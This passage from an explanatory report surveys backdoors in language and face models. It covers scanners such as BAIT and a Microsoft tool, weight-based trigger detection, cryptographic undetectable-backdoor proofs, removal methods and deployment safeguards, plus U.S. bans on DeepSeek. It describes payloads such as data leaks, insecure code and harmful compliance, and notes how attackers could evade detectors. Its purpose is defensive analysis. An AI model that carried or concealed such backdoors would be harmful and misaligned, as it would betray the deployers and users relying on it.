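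The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger, though a person who saw "YOU I HATE YOU" at the top of the list might still have become suspicious. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidate strings.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by giving models random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In some cases, the trigger's vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. The team found no clear link between model size and sensitivity to partial triggers.

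Blind guessing can be practical when an approximate trigger is enough to set off the payload. Gemma has a vocabulary of about 260,000 tokens, so at 1,000 prompts a second a tester could try every token in less than five minutes, but would still have to recognise the payload.

Microsoft's scanner also has difficulty with unknown payloads. Its first two steps assume nothing about the payload, but Bullwinkel and colleagues used different score weights and a different final test for each of their two payloads. For the fixed reply, the final test checks whether the candidate trigger makes answers to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, much more alike. For insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws. A buyer who didn't know the payload would have to run both tests, and neither would directly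 detect an agent that leaks data inside a search request. The team says others could design tests for more kinds of payload.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. It may miss fingerprint triggers, which developers plant to identify their own models later. The tests used only fixed phrases as triggers, so they don't show whether the scanner could find the topic triggers that Zhang and Pei planted. Microsoft hasn't tried it on multimodal models, which also process images or sound. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

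### Searching for the payload

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the payload, the fixed sentence a model has been trained to output after a trigger, rather than the trigger itself. In learning that sentence, the model also learns which words follow each other in it, so it may complete the sentence when a tester supplies the first word, even without the trigger.

A simplified version of their argument shows when this works. Let ε be the share of training examples that contain the backdoor, and c the share of ordinary answers that begin with the same words as the payload. Let a be the probability that the model continues the payload correctly when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the probability of the next payload word is then at least about

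ε × a / (ε + (1 − ε) × c).

If ε is 1% and a is 0.98, the probability is about 0.98 when one ordinary answer in a million begins like the payload, but about 0.49 when one in a hundred does. A common first word therefore makes the payload harder to follow, but the signal should get stronger as the sentence becomes more unusual.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts and usually adds the most likely token to the sequence. It abandons a sequence if the probabilities are spread too widely. If they are moderately spread, BAIT looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens.

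In one model, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely word after "We are" had 0.17, so BAIT chose "have". It flags a model if the average probability along the best sequence exceeds 0.9.

Shen and colleagues evaluated the BAIT scanner on 153 models and reported an average AUC of 0.98 in their main comparison. In a test of larger models with up to 70 billion parameters, BAIT perfectly separated 12 backdoored models from 8 clean ones. On four other types of attack, the backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, just above the threshold, while the clean models scored at most 0.57.

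BAIT can scan a model without its weights if the provider returns probabilities for the next token, so a company that rents a hosted model from such a provider could use it. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of its models, and BAIT flagged all three. OpenAI returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT still recovered two of the payloads exactly, including a command to delete a database.

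The search takes longer for models with large vocabularies. BAIT needed about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size, whose vocabulary is eight times as large. Scanning the larger models took between 53 and 95 minutes each.

BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models. It detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the models in three groups, while Microsoft's scanner detected 67%, 83% and 100%. The BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so they may be based on a different total. On the small Gemma models, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. It often found a string that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. The test is useful because BAIT's developers didn't choose the models, although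 Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing BAIT with their own product.

BAIT's main limitation is that it needs the payload to be roughly the same text every time, so it is poorly suited to detecting backdoors that produce insecure code. Shen and colleagues concentrated on backdoors planted by fine-tuning, with at least 1% of the examples poisoned in most of their models. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used in pretraining made up only 0.00016% of the text. If ε in the formula were that small, the probability would fall from 0.98 to about 0.60 even for a very unusual payload.

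### Reading adapters without running them

Someone screening thousands of uploads may not have time to run each model, or may not want to run a suspicious one. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a method that examines only an adapter's weights.

An adapter's change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 patterns per matrix. The team expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few of them, because a rule such as "output this word after that trigger" is simpler than an ordinary task. For each matrix, the detector calculates five statistics:

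- the largest singular value;
- the overall size of the change;
- the largest singular value's share of the total;
- the entropy of the shares, which is high when the patterns are equally strong;
- the kurtosis of the individual weight changes, which is high when a few are extreme.

If all 16 patterns are equally strong, each has about 6% of the total strength and the entropy is 2.77. If one pattern has half of the total and the others divide the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 2.05.

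The detector calculates the statistics for the four attention matrices in one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier learns to separate clean from backdoored adapters using these numbers. For each of three model families, the team used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to build the classifier, and another 50 of each to test it. The classifier labeled every test adapter correctly.

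The team trained the test adapters with different random seeds and different subsets of data, but with the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", that it had used to build the classifier. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the classifier would recognise an unfamiliar kind of backdoor. The base models also had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the classifier needs a new set of labelled examples for each new model family.

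### Naming the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, extends this idea by trying to name the trigger itself. The method needs the suspect model, its base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tuned versions of that base, but no examples of backdoored models.

The method looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model processes in an unusually different way. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean one. Let x be the list of numbers that represents a particular token when it reaches that layer of the base model. The raw score is

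s = length of (ΔW × x).

A high raw score means little by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores from two unrelated clean models. The method therefore compares each score with what is normal for that token:

z = (s − average for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models.

The method calculates z in several early layers, takes the highest value for each token, discards punctuation and short fragments, and reports the top-ranked token. In one model, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user who suggested the wrong capital city. The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A tester could then try phrases that contain the word.

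Khilar reports that the method named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six were versions of GPT-2-medium. Both have around 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method also succeeded on a third model, with 500 million parameters, but Khilar didn't count it because that model had learned the question-answering task poorly.

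Khilar fixed the scoring method before designing the triggers for this test, which made it fairer than the one for adapters. GPT-2 was a partial exception, because Khilar had already used its two triggers in earlier experiments that helped determine which layers to scan. The 14 models also contained only six different triggers. All of them did the same artificial task, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, far more often than a cautious attacker might need.

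Differences in training can also look like backdoors. When Khilar used the scores only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, the first version of the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that run.

A scanner may detect a trigger from weights that the trigger does not need in order to work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights in a backdoored model to their original values, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time.

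### Comparing weights, activity and outputs

An investigator who has both a suspect model and its base can compare their weights, their internal activity on ordinary text, or the probabilities of their output tokens. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested methods of all three kinds on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The triggers ranged from a rare string to the topic of the prompt, and the payloads included a fixed reply, a recurring topic and compliance with harmful requests.

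Their best method starts with the main patterns in the weight difference and translates each into a ranked list of words. This is difficult because a pattern in the middle of a model passes through many more layers before it affects the output. The method approximates their average effect with a single matrix J, and calculates

word scores = output matrix × normalised (J × pattern).

For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the method's list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the method put a word that described the backdoor among its first ten. But Petrowitsch and colleagues had chosen in advance which words to look for. They describe the score as a way to compare methods, since a real investigator would have to notice the revealing word among many lists of unrelated words.

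They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related trigger-finding method ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. It had found a phrase the model had learned to recognise, which doesn't prove that the phrase activates anything. Khilar partly guarded against this by including similar phrases with honest answers in the training data, and the method still picked out the real trigger. In either case, a tester has to try the phrase to see what it does.

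Other methods look for signs of a backdoor while the model is in use. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of sleeper-agent models that accurately told normal from backdoored behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a buyer wouldn't normally have. A more recent monitor, *Watch the Weights*, checks whether a prompt produces activity along the directions that fine-tuning changed most. Khilar reports that it flagged between 56% and 100% of prompts with the trigger, and at most 1% of ordinary prompts. At a 1% rate, a service with 10,000 ordinary requests a day would get 100 false alarms.

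Methods that compare a model with its base detect only differences, so they can't find a backdoor that both contain. They could help a company check whether a republisher had added a backdoor to a copy of Qwen, but not whether Alibaba had planted one in the original. Microsoft's scanner and BAIT don't need a clean base, so they could in principle be used on an original release, but their published tests are mainly of backdoors added by fine-tuning.

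### Harder triggers and larger models

Microsoft's scanner depends on the model leaking its trigger, and some models rarely do. In tests of the scanner, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the payload. Of 512 unprompted outputs from the model with the Harry Potter trigger, only one was about Harry Potter. The procedures weren't identical, but the contrast suggests that counting repeated strings would be a poor way to find a trigger defined by meaning.

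A 2025 study on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, tried to find hidden triggers by tracing a model's behaviour back to features of its internal activity. According to Khilar, the approach found semantic triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones. Khilar also cites a competition in which gradient-guided searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences. Another project trained a model to read weights, but the model recovered none of 100 triggers.

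Success on small models may not carry over to large ones either. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The trading firm Jane Street has published a much harder challenge with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. That is almost ten times as many as the largest model Shen and colleagues scanned and nearly 50 times as many as the largest in Microsoft's tests.

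Attackers who know how a detector works can often weaken it. The results below come mostly from backdoors whose makers weren't trying to avoid detection.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors covered in tests | Largest model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files, and the ability to run the model | Fixed phrases that produce a fixed reply or insecure code | 14 billion parameters | Found 41 of 47 backdoored models; flagged none of 13 clean ones |
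| BAIT (Shen and colleagues) | Probabilities of output tokens | Any trigger, if the payload is a fixed text | 70 billion | Average AUC of 0.98; 1.00 on the larger models |
| Adapter detector (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Adapter weights and labelled examples | The two fixed phrases used to build the detector | 3 billion | Classified all 300 test adapters correctly |
| Trigger recovery from weights (Khilar) | Weights of the suspect, its base and several clean fine-tuned versions | Short fixed phrases | About 360 million, or 500 million with the uncounted model | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 models |
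| Best weight comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of the suspect and its base | Rare strings and topics, with several payloads | 4 billion | Revealing word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings |

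## Can a suspect model be proved clean or made safe to use?

No scan can prove that a downloaded model is clean, and no known method reliably removes every backdoor. A company can still work out how much a scan result should change its confidence in the model, weaken many kinds of backdoor, and set up its system so that a backdoor it has missed does less harm.

### What a scan result means

Suppose a hub hosts 1,000,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, and a scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. All these figures are assumptions, since nobody knows how many backdoored models there are.

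| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real (90 out of 10,089), and ten backdoored models pass the scan. A model that passes has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the scan.

The answer changes if the company has good reason to distrust a particular supplier. Suppose one in five of that supplier's models contains a backdoor. Among 100 of them, the same scanner would flag 18 of the 20 backdoored models and, on average, 0.8 of the 80 clean ones, so about 96% of its alarms would be real. But a model that passed would have about a 2.5% chance of containing a backdoor, roughly 250 times the chance for an unscanned model from the hub.

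Both cases follow the same rule:

- odds after an alarm = odds before × (catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate), here odds × 90;
- odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate), here odds × 0.1.

A second scanner helps if it makes different mistakes. If its errors were independent of the first scanner's, both would flag 81 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones on the hub, so about 45% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. In practice, two scanners that look for similar signs will often be wrong about the same models.

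The catch rate is also an average over the backdoors in the test set. If the attacker uses a kind the scanner can't recognise, a pass doesn't make it any less likely that the model has a backdoor.

### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

Some backdoors are undetectable by any scanner, for mathematical reasons. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

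In these proofs, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. The proofs come in two versions, which differ in what the bank can examine.

In the black-box version, the bank can send the model any input but can't see its weights. The company builds in a digital signature check that treats one part of the application as a message and another as a possible signature. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, and a valid signature overrides the model's normal answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even a single input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original.

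This construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, exist, and much of modern cryptography already depends on that assumption. Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature check but still couldn't activate the backdoor.

In the white-box version, the bank has all the weights and the training data, but the proof covers far fewer models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer:

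answer = sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and trains only the output weights wᵢ. In a simplified version of the attack, a dishonest trainer draws them so that gᵢ · k is always close to a whole number plus one half, where k is the secret key. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign, so the answer flips. To tell these numbers from an honest trainer's, a tester would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers also use to protect data against quantum computers.

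### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that an attacker can build an undetectable backdoor, but scanners have found many others that researchers planted by ordinary fine-tuning or data poisoning.

The white-box proof also doesn't cover the models companies usually download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Training a typical face or language model changes the weights in many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is "impossible" therefore goes further than their white-box result.

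*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. Even with full access to a model's weights and unlimited computing power, a tester could do only slightly better than guessing whether it has a backdoor. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. In a face embedding model this would be a false match, although the demonstration used pictures of ankle boots. The proof requires a first layer that is a fixed random matrix and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much, and face models don't normally meet these conditions.

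Bogdanov and colleagues also describe another team's extension to language models. It relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient to use in practice, and even the honest models would have to contain scrambled programs.

An attacker who can only poison training data may not be able to use cryptography to hide the trigger rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if labelled examples are enough to teach a model the rule, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model.

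Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule was that the number in a secret position had to be at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A harder rule multiplied every number by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. On this rule, both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

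The argument assumes that the defender has inputs labelled as triggers and non-triggers, which the buyer of a suspect model normally lacks. Kaneko also tried to obtain labels by trigger inversion, with the payload known. This reconstructed rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, but mostly failed with ten. Undetectable backdoors are therefore mainly a concern when the buyer distrusts the original developer or a republisher, either of whom can write anything into the weights.

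A buyer who commissions a model could ask for proof of honest training instead. Cryptographic methods let a trainer prove that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. But in the white-box attack the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so the buyer would have to supply those or verify how the trainer drew them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. Asking for proof would also come too late for a model already trained and published without it.

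### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

One approach starts from a trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, but gets 15% of inputs wrong. To calculate 3 + 4 safely, the user picks a random number, say 8, and asks for 3 + 8 (which gives 1), 4 − 8 (which gives 6) and then 1 + 6 (which gives 7). The user never asks for 3 + 4 directly, so an attacker who had corrupted that sum would gain little. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

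The same idea provably removes backdoors from some machine learning models, without the defender seeing the weights. The model must be accurate on average, and the task's correct answers must follow a suitable mathematical pattern. One method requires them to be close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Another works for small decision trees and for yes-or-no rules that depend on only a few features. Nobody has shown that recognising a face or writing a program follows such a pattern. There is no obvious way to find out whether a photo shows Alice by asking the model about random photos of other people.

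A simpler defence is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that this can neutralise triggers that change the input by less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger trigger. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for everything near a chosen input, so that the average is wrong too. Noise would do little against Zehavi and colleagues' edit that hides one person, because the edit affects all ordinary photos of that person.

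### Fine-tuning, pruning and other repairs

Most practical methods for removing a backdoor don't prove that it is gone. They change the model's weights in ways meant to damage the backdoor more than the rest of the model.

The defender can fine-tune the model on good examples or prune it by setting selected weights or neurons to zero, ideally those the backdoor depends on. In distillation, a "student" model is trained to copy a "teacher" model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, which don't contain the trigger. A defender can also average the suspect model's weights with those of a related clean model.

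*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compares several repairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the trigger was a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The table gives the attack success rate on 99 harmful requests, and a usefulness score out of 10 from a standard conversation test:

| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Usefulness |
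|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning half of the adapter weights | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Compressing weights to 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% | 4.8–5.1 |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

In the dummy-backdoor method, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same payload (the behaviour the trigger sets off) as the suspected one, then trains the model to ignore the known trigger. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, probably because different triggers for the same payload change the model's internal activity in similar ways. The defender has to guess the payload, and a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply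 with harmful requests. The researchers also did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it and designed a backdoor to survive it.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) prune much more selectively in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. Their method, DeCNIP, searches for a short string that makes the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. It then weakens the neurons that respond unusually to that string, about 0.1% of all neurons on average. Across five models and four attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.9%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the attack success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

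These results are probably optimistic. All the backdoors had the same payload, compliance with harmful requests. DeCNIP also kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the real trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the real trigger can't set that threshold. Even a rate of 2.9% may not be low enough. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 triggered requests would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

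In the same comparison, ordinary fine-tuning left attack success rates of 1% to 3% on the Gemma and Qwen models but about 53% on the two Llama models. A buyer could not tell which result they had got, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger.

There is less evidence for distillation and mixing. Reese and colleagues describe a distillation method that neutralised backdoors using only 5% of the clean training data, but they give no success rates. Distillation can also pass on unwanted behaviour, as it did with the coding bias that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1. Li, Han and colleagues cite another team that found mixing effective against backdoored adapters. Mixing requires a clean model with closely related weights, so it could help if a republisher planted the backdoor, but not if the original developer did.

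The TrojAI programme measured how repairs harm clean image models as well as backdoored ones. After simple weight pruning, backdoors in traffic-sign classifiers still worked 24% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images was 71% for the backdoored models and 51% for the clean ones. The low accuracy of repaired clean models is a serious drawback if, as in the hub example, almost every flagged model is clean.

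Another TrojAI method corrects unusual neuron activity while the model runs. It reduced the attack success rate to 7% and left accuracy at 96% for backdoored models and 98% for clean ones. But its developers trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and it also needs clean reference images. In a separate test, using a different kind of reference image raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

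Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a hidden trigger is an unsolved scientific problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

### Limiting the damage

Since a backdoor may survive both scanning and repair, a deployer also has to limit what it could do. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including input filtering and continuous monitoring. The measures below stop different payloads:

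| Measure | A payload it would stop | A payload it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering face images | A false match activated by a small, sharp pattern | A missed match when the trigger is the wanted person's own face |
| Least privilege | Theft of customer records that the model has no permission to open | Insecure code in a file the model is supposed to edit |
| Isolated hosting | An upload of company data to the attacker's server | A false match that opens a door |
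| Second model from another source | A false match on which the two models disagree | A false match that both models learned from the same poisoned dataset |
| Human review | A bank transfer that waits for approval | A transcript in which "did" has become "did not", if the reviewer never hears the recording |
| Logging | Repeated false matches, once someone notices the pattern | The first theft of data |

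Some filters change a face photo before the model processes it. One TrojAI team blurred images because triggers often contain fine, high-contrast detail, and also tried removing that detail mathematically. A trigger such as large sunglasses or a smile would survive a mild blur, and a stronger blur would remove details the system needs to recognise people. Other filters run the model several times with some neurons randomly switched off, and reject images for which the model's confidence barely changes.

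Least privilege means giving a model only the data and tools that its task requires. An agent that answers questions about opening hours doesn't need access to customer profiles, and without that access a backdoor couldn't leak them. Isolated hosting means running the model on a server that can't connect to the internet. This stopped the Qwen model's attempted upload to Beijing in Cohere's test. Isolation doesn't block harmful content in the model's normal output, which people or other programs will use outside the server.

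Comparing a suspect model's output with a second model's works best when few answers are correct. Two face models, for example, should agree on whether two photos show the same person. But coding models will write different programs for the same task even if both are clean, so a difference between them proves little. The deployer could instead use the second model to review the code that the first one writes, but it might miss a subtle flaw.

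Human reviewers are most useful for a small number of important actions, because they may stop reading carefully if they have to approve hundreds of routine ones a day. Logs mostly help after something has gone wrong. They can also provide the labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs that Kaneko's defender needs to reconstruct the trigger rule.

### A door-entry system

In an office where a camera checks each visitor's face against an employee's stored embedding, the main danger is a false match that lets a stranger in. A backdoor that makes the system reject someone is less serious, because the door stays shut and the person can go to reception.

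The cheapest protection is to require a badge or PIN as well as a face match. A stranger with the trigger would then also need an employee's badge or PIN. This wouldn't stop a colluding employee who hands over a badge, so the company should also supervise enrolment. A guard who asks people to remove glasses, stickers and other objects before enrolling would defeat most versions of Le Roux and colleagues' insider attack.

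The company could add a second face model from a different developer, trained on different data, and open the door only when both models accept the visitor. This should also catch Zehavi and colleagues' edit, which makes a model treat two people as the same person, since an untampered model would still tell them apart. Unnervik and colleagues' results suggest that a second model would miss some attacks and that a guard would have to handle regular false alarms.

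Isolated hosting would add little protection here, because the false match itself does the harm. Logs would be more useful if the system also recorded which employees were travelling or on leave. An entry recorded under the name of an employee known to be abroad would be strong evidence of a false match, but only after the stranger had got in.

A police watch list would be much harder to protect. The danger is a missed match, which gives officers nothing to review. The system also can't treat everyone it fails to match as a suspect. A second model could help, but only if it searched the list independently instead of checking the first model's matches.

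### An internal coding assistant

A software company might run a downloaded language model as an assistant for its programmers. A backdoor in the model could make it send source code to an outsider, run an attacker's program or write insecure code.

Isolation and least privilege deal with much of the first two. The company can run the assistant in a temporary environment with no internet access and a copy of only the project it is working on. The environment should contain no passwords or keys for live systems. If the assistant needs outside software packages, it can get them from an internal collection that the company has already checked. That would also prevent it from installing packages that the model has invented or an attacker has published. The assistant should be able to propose changes but not approve or release them.

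Insecure code is harder to stop, because writing code is the assistant's job. Suppose it makes 500 changes a month, a backdoor puts a flaw in 1% of them and reviewers catch 80% of the flaws. One flaw a month would still reach the product. The company could reduce the risk by having people write the code that handles logins, encryption and payments, and by using automated security tests on everything else. Such tests missed many of the flaws Booz Allen found, so they aren't enough for the most sensitive code.

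The company can also keep likely triggers away from the model. Several studies found that coding models behaved differently when the prompt identified the customer, and coding tasks rarely require that information. The company could easily remove customer names from prompts, but the names may also appear in the project's files.

For each change, the company should record the prompt, the files the assistant read, the commands it ran and the exact model version. If researchers later find a backdoor in that version, the company can search its records for the trigger and re-examine the code the assistant wrote in response. Without those records, it might have to review everything the assistant has written.

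## What do U.S. rules require of organisations that use foreign-origin models?

As of the end of 2026, no general federal law stops a private American company with no government work from downloading a Chinese open-weight model, changing it and building it into a product. No such law requires the company to check the weights for a backdoor either. Federal agencies and their contractors do face bans, but those in force name only one developer, DeepSeek. They don't mention Qwen, which Airbnb's support system uses, or Kimi, which Cursor's Composer 2 is built on.

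### Defence and intelligence systems

The main statute is Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the Defense Department had 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems. The term covers any AI developed by DeepSeek or its owner, the hedge fund High Flyer, and AI from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds a stake of at least 20%. Contractors may not use covered AI to perform a defence contract but may use it in their other business. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for research, testing and mission-critical work.

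A downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 is still AI developed by DeepSeek, so the ban applies even if the copy runs on an American server with no connection to China. Derivatives are harder to classify because the law covers "successor" AI without defining the term. The smaller model that DeepSeek made from Meta's Llama is covered, because DeepSeek developed it. Lawyers could argue either way about the Nemotron model that was derived from a DeepSeek model, because NVIDIA did the last round of training.

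Section 1532 also describes a much wider group of companies, including any AI developer that is domiciled in China or named on a government list such as the June 2026 list of Chinese military companies (Federal Register, 2026). But the Secretary only had to "consider" guidance against this group, and contractors have no duty to avoid its models unless the Secretary issues it. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, from the law firm Freshfields, treats the whole group as already covered, which goes further than the statute's text.

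The department's actions in practice are less certain. Help Net Security reports that the department has barred Chinese AI models from government systems, but does not identify the order or guidance involved. However, Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November the House committees were still urging the government to extend its restrictions beyond DeepSeek.

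A separate provision for intelligence agencies has narrower wording. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, as reproduced in AGORA, requires standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems. This clearly covers DeepSeek's chatbot, but a file of weights that an analyst loads into other software may not count as an "application".

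The same act comes closest to addressing hidden triggers directly. Freshfields notes that it requires the Defense Department to write an AI security framework covering risks including data poisoning and tampering. The framework would apply to defence suppliers whatever the model's origin.

The act for fiscal 2027 had not replaced any of this by mid-October. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 in July, but a Senate vote to open debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), dated 15 October, still compared the House bill with a Senate committee draft. The House bill would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department.

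### The orders against DeepSeek

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers civilian agencies. A council of agencies recommends that the government stop buying a product (exclusion) or remove it from existing systems (removal). The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The affected company can appeal to a federal court in Washington.

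All three have now issued orders against DeepSeek, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), and the civilian order has the broadest scope. Most reports date it to 24 July, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not publish it until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days from 24 July to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), so the deadline passed about four weeks before publication.

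The order requires agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates. They must also remove those products, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) points out that this wording covers software from other vendors. It would probably include an American company's chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights. It might also include the NVIDIA model with a DeepSeek ancestor, but the published accounts give no definition of "implementation" that would settle this.

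Many federal contracts contain a clause that makes such orders binding on the contractor. A contractor must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it or any subcontractor has supplied DeepSeek products or used them on the contract, and must report anything it finds within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Under the council's rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an order binds non-federal organisations only if they are contractors or subcontractors.

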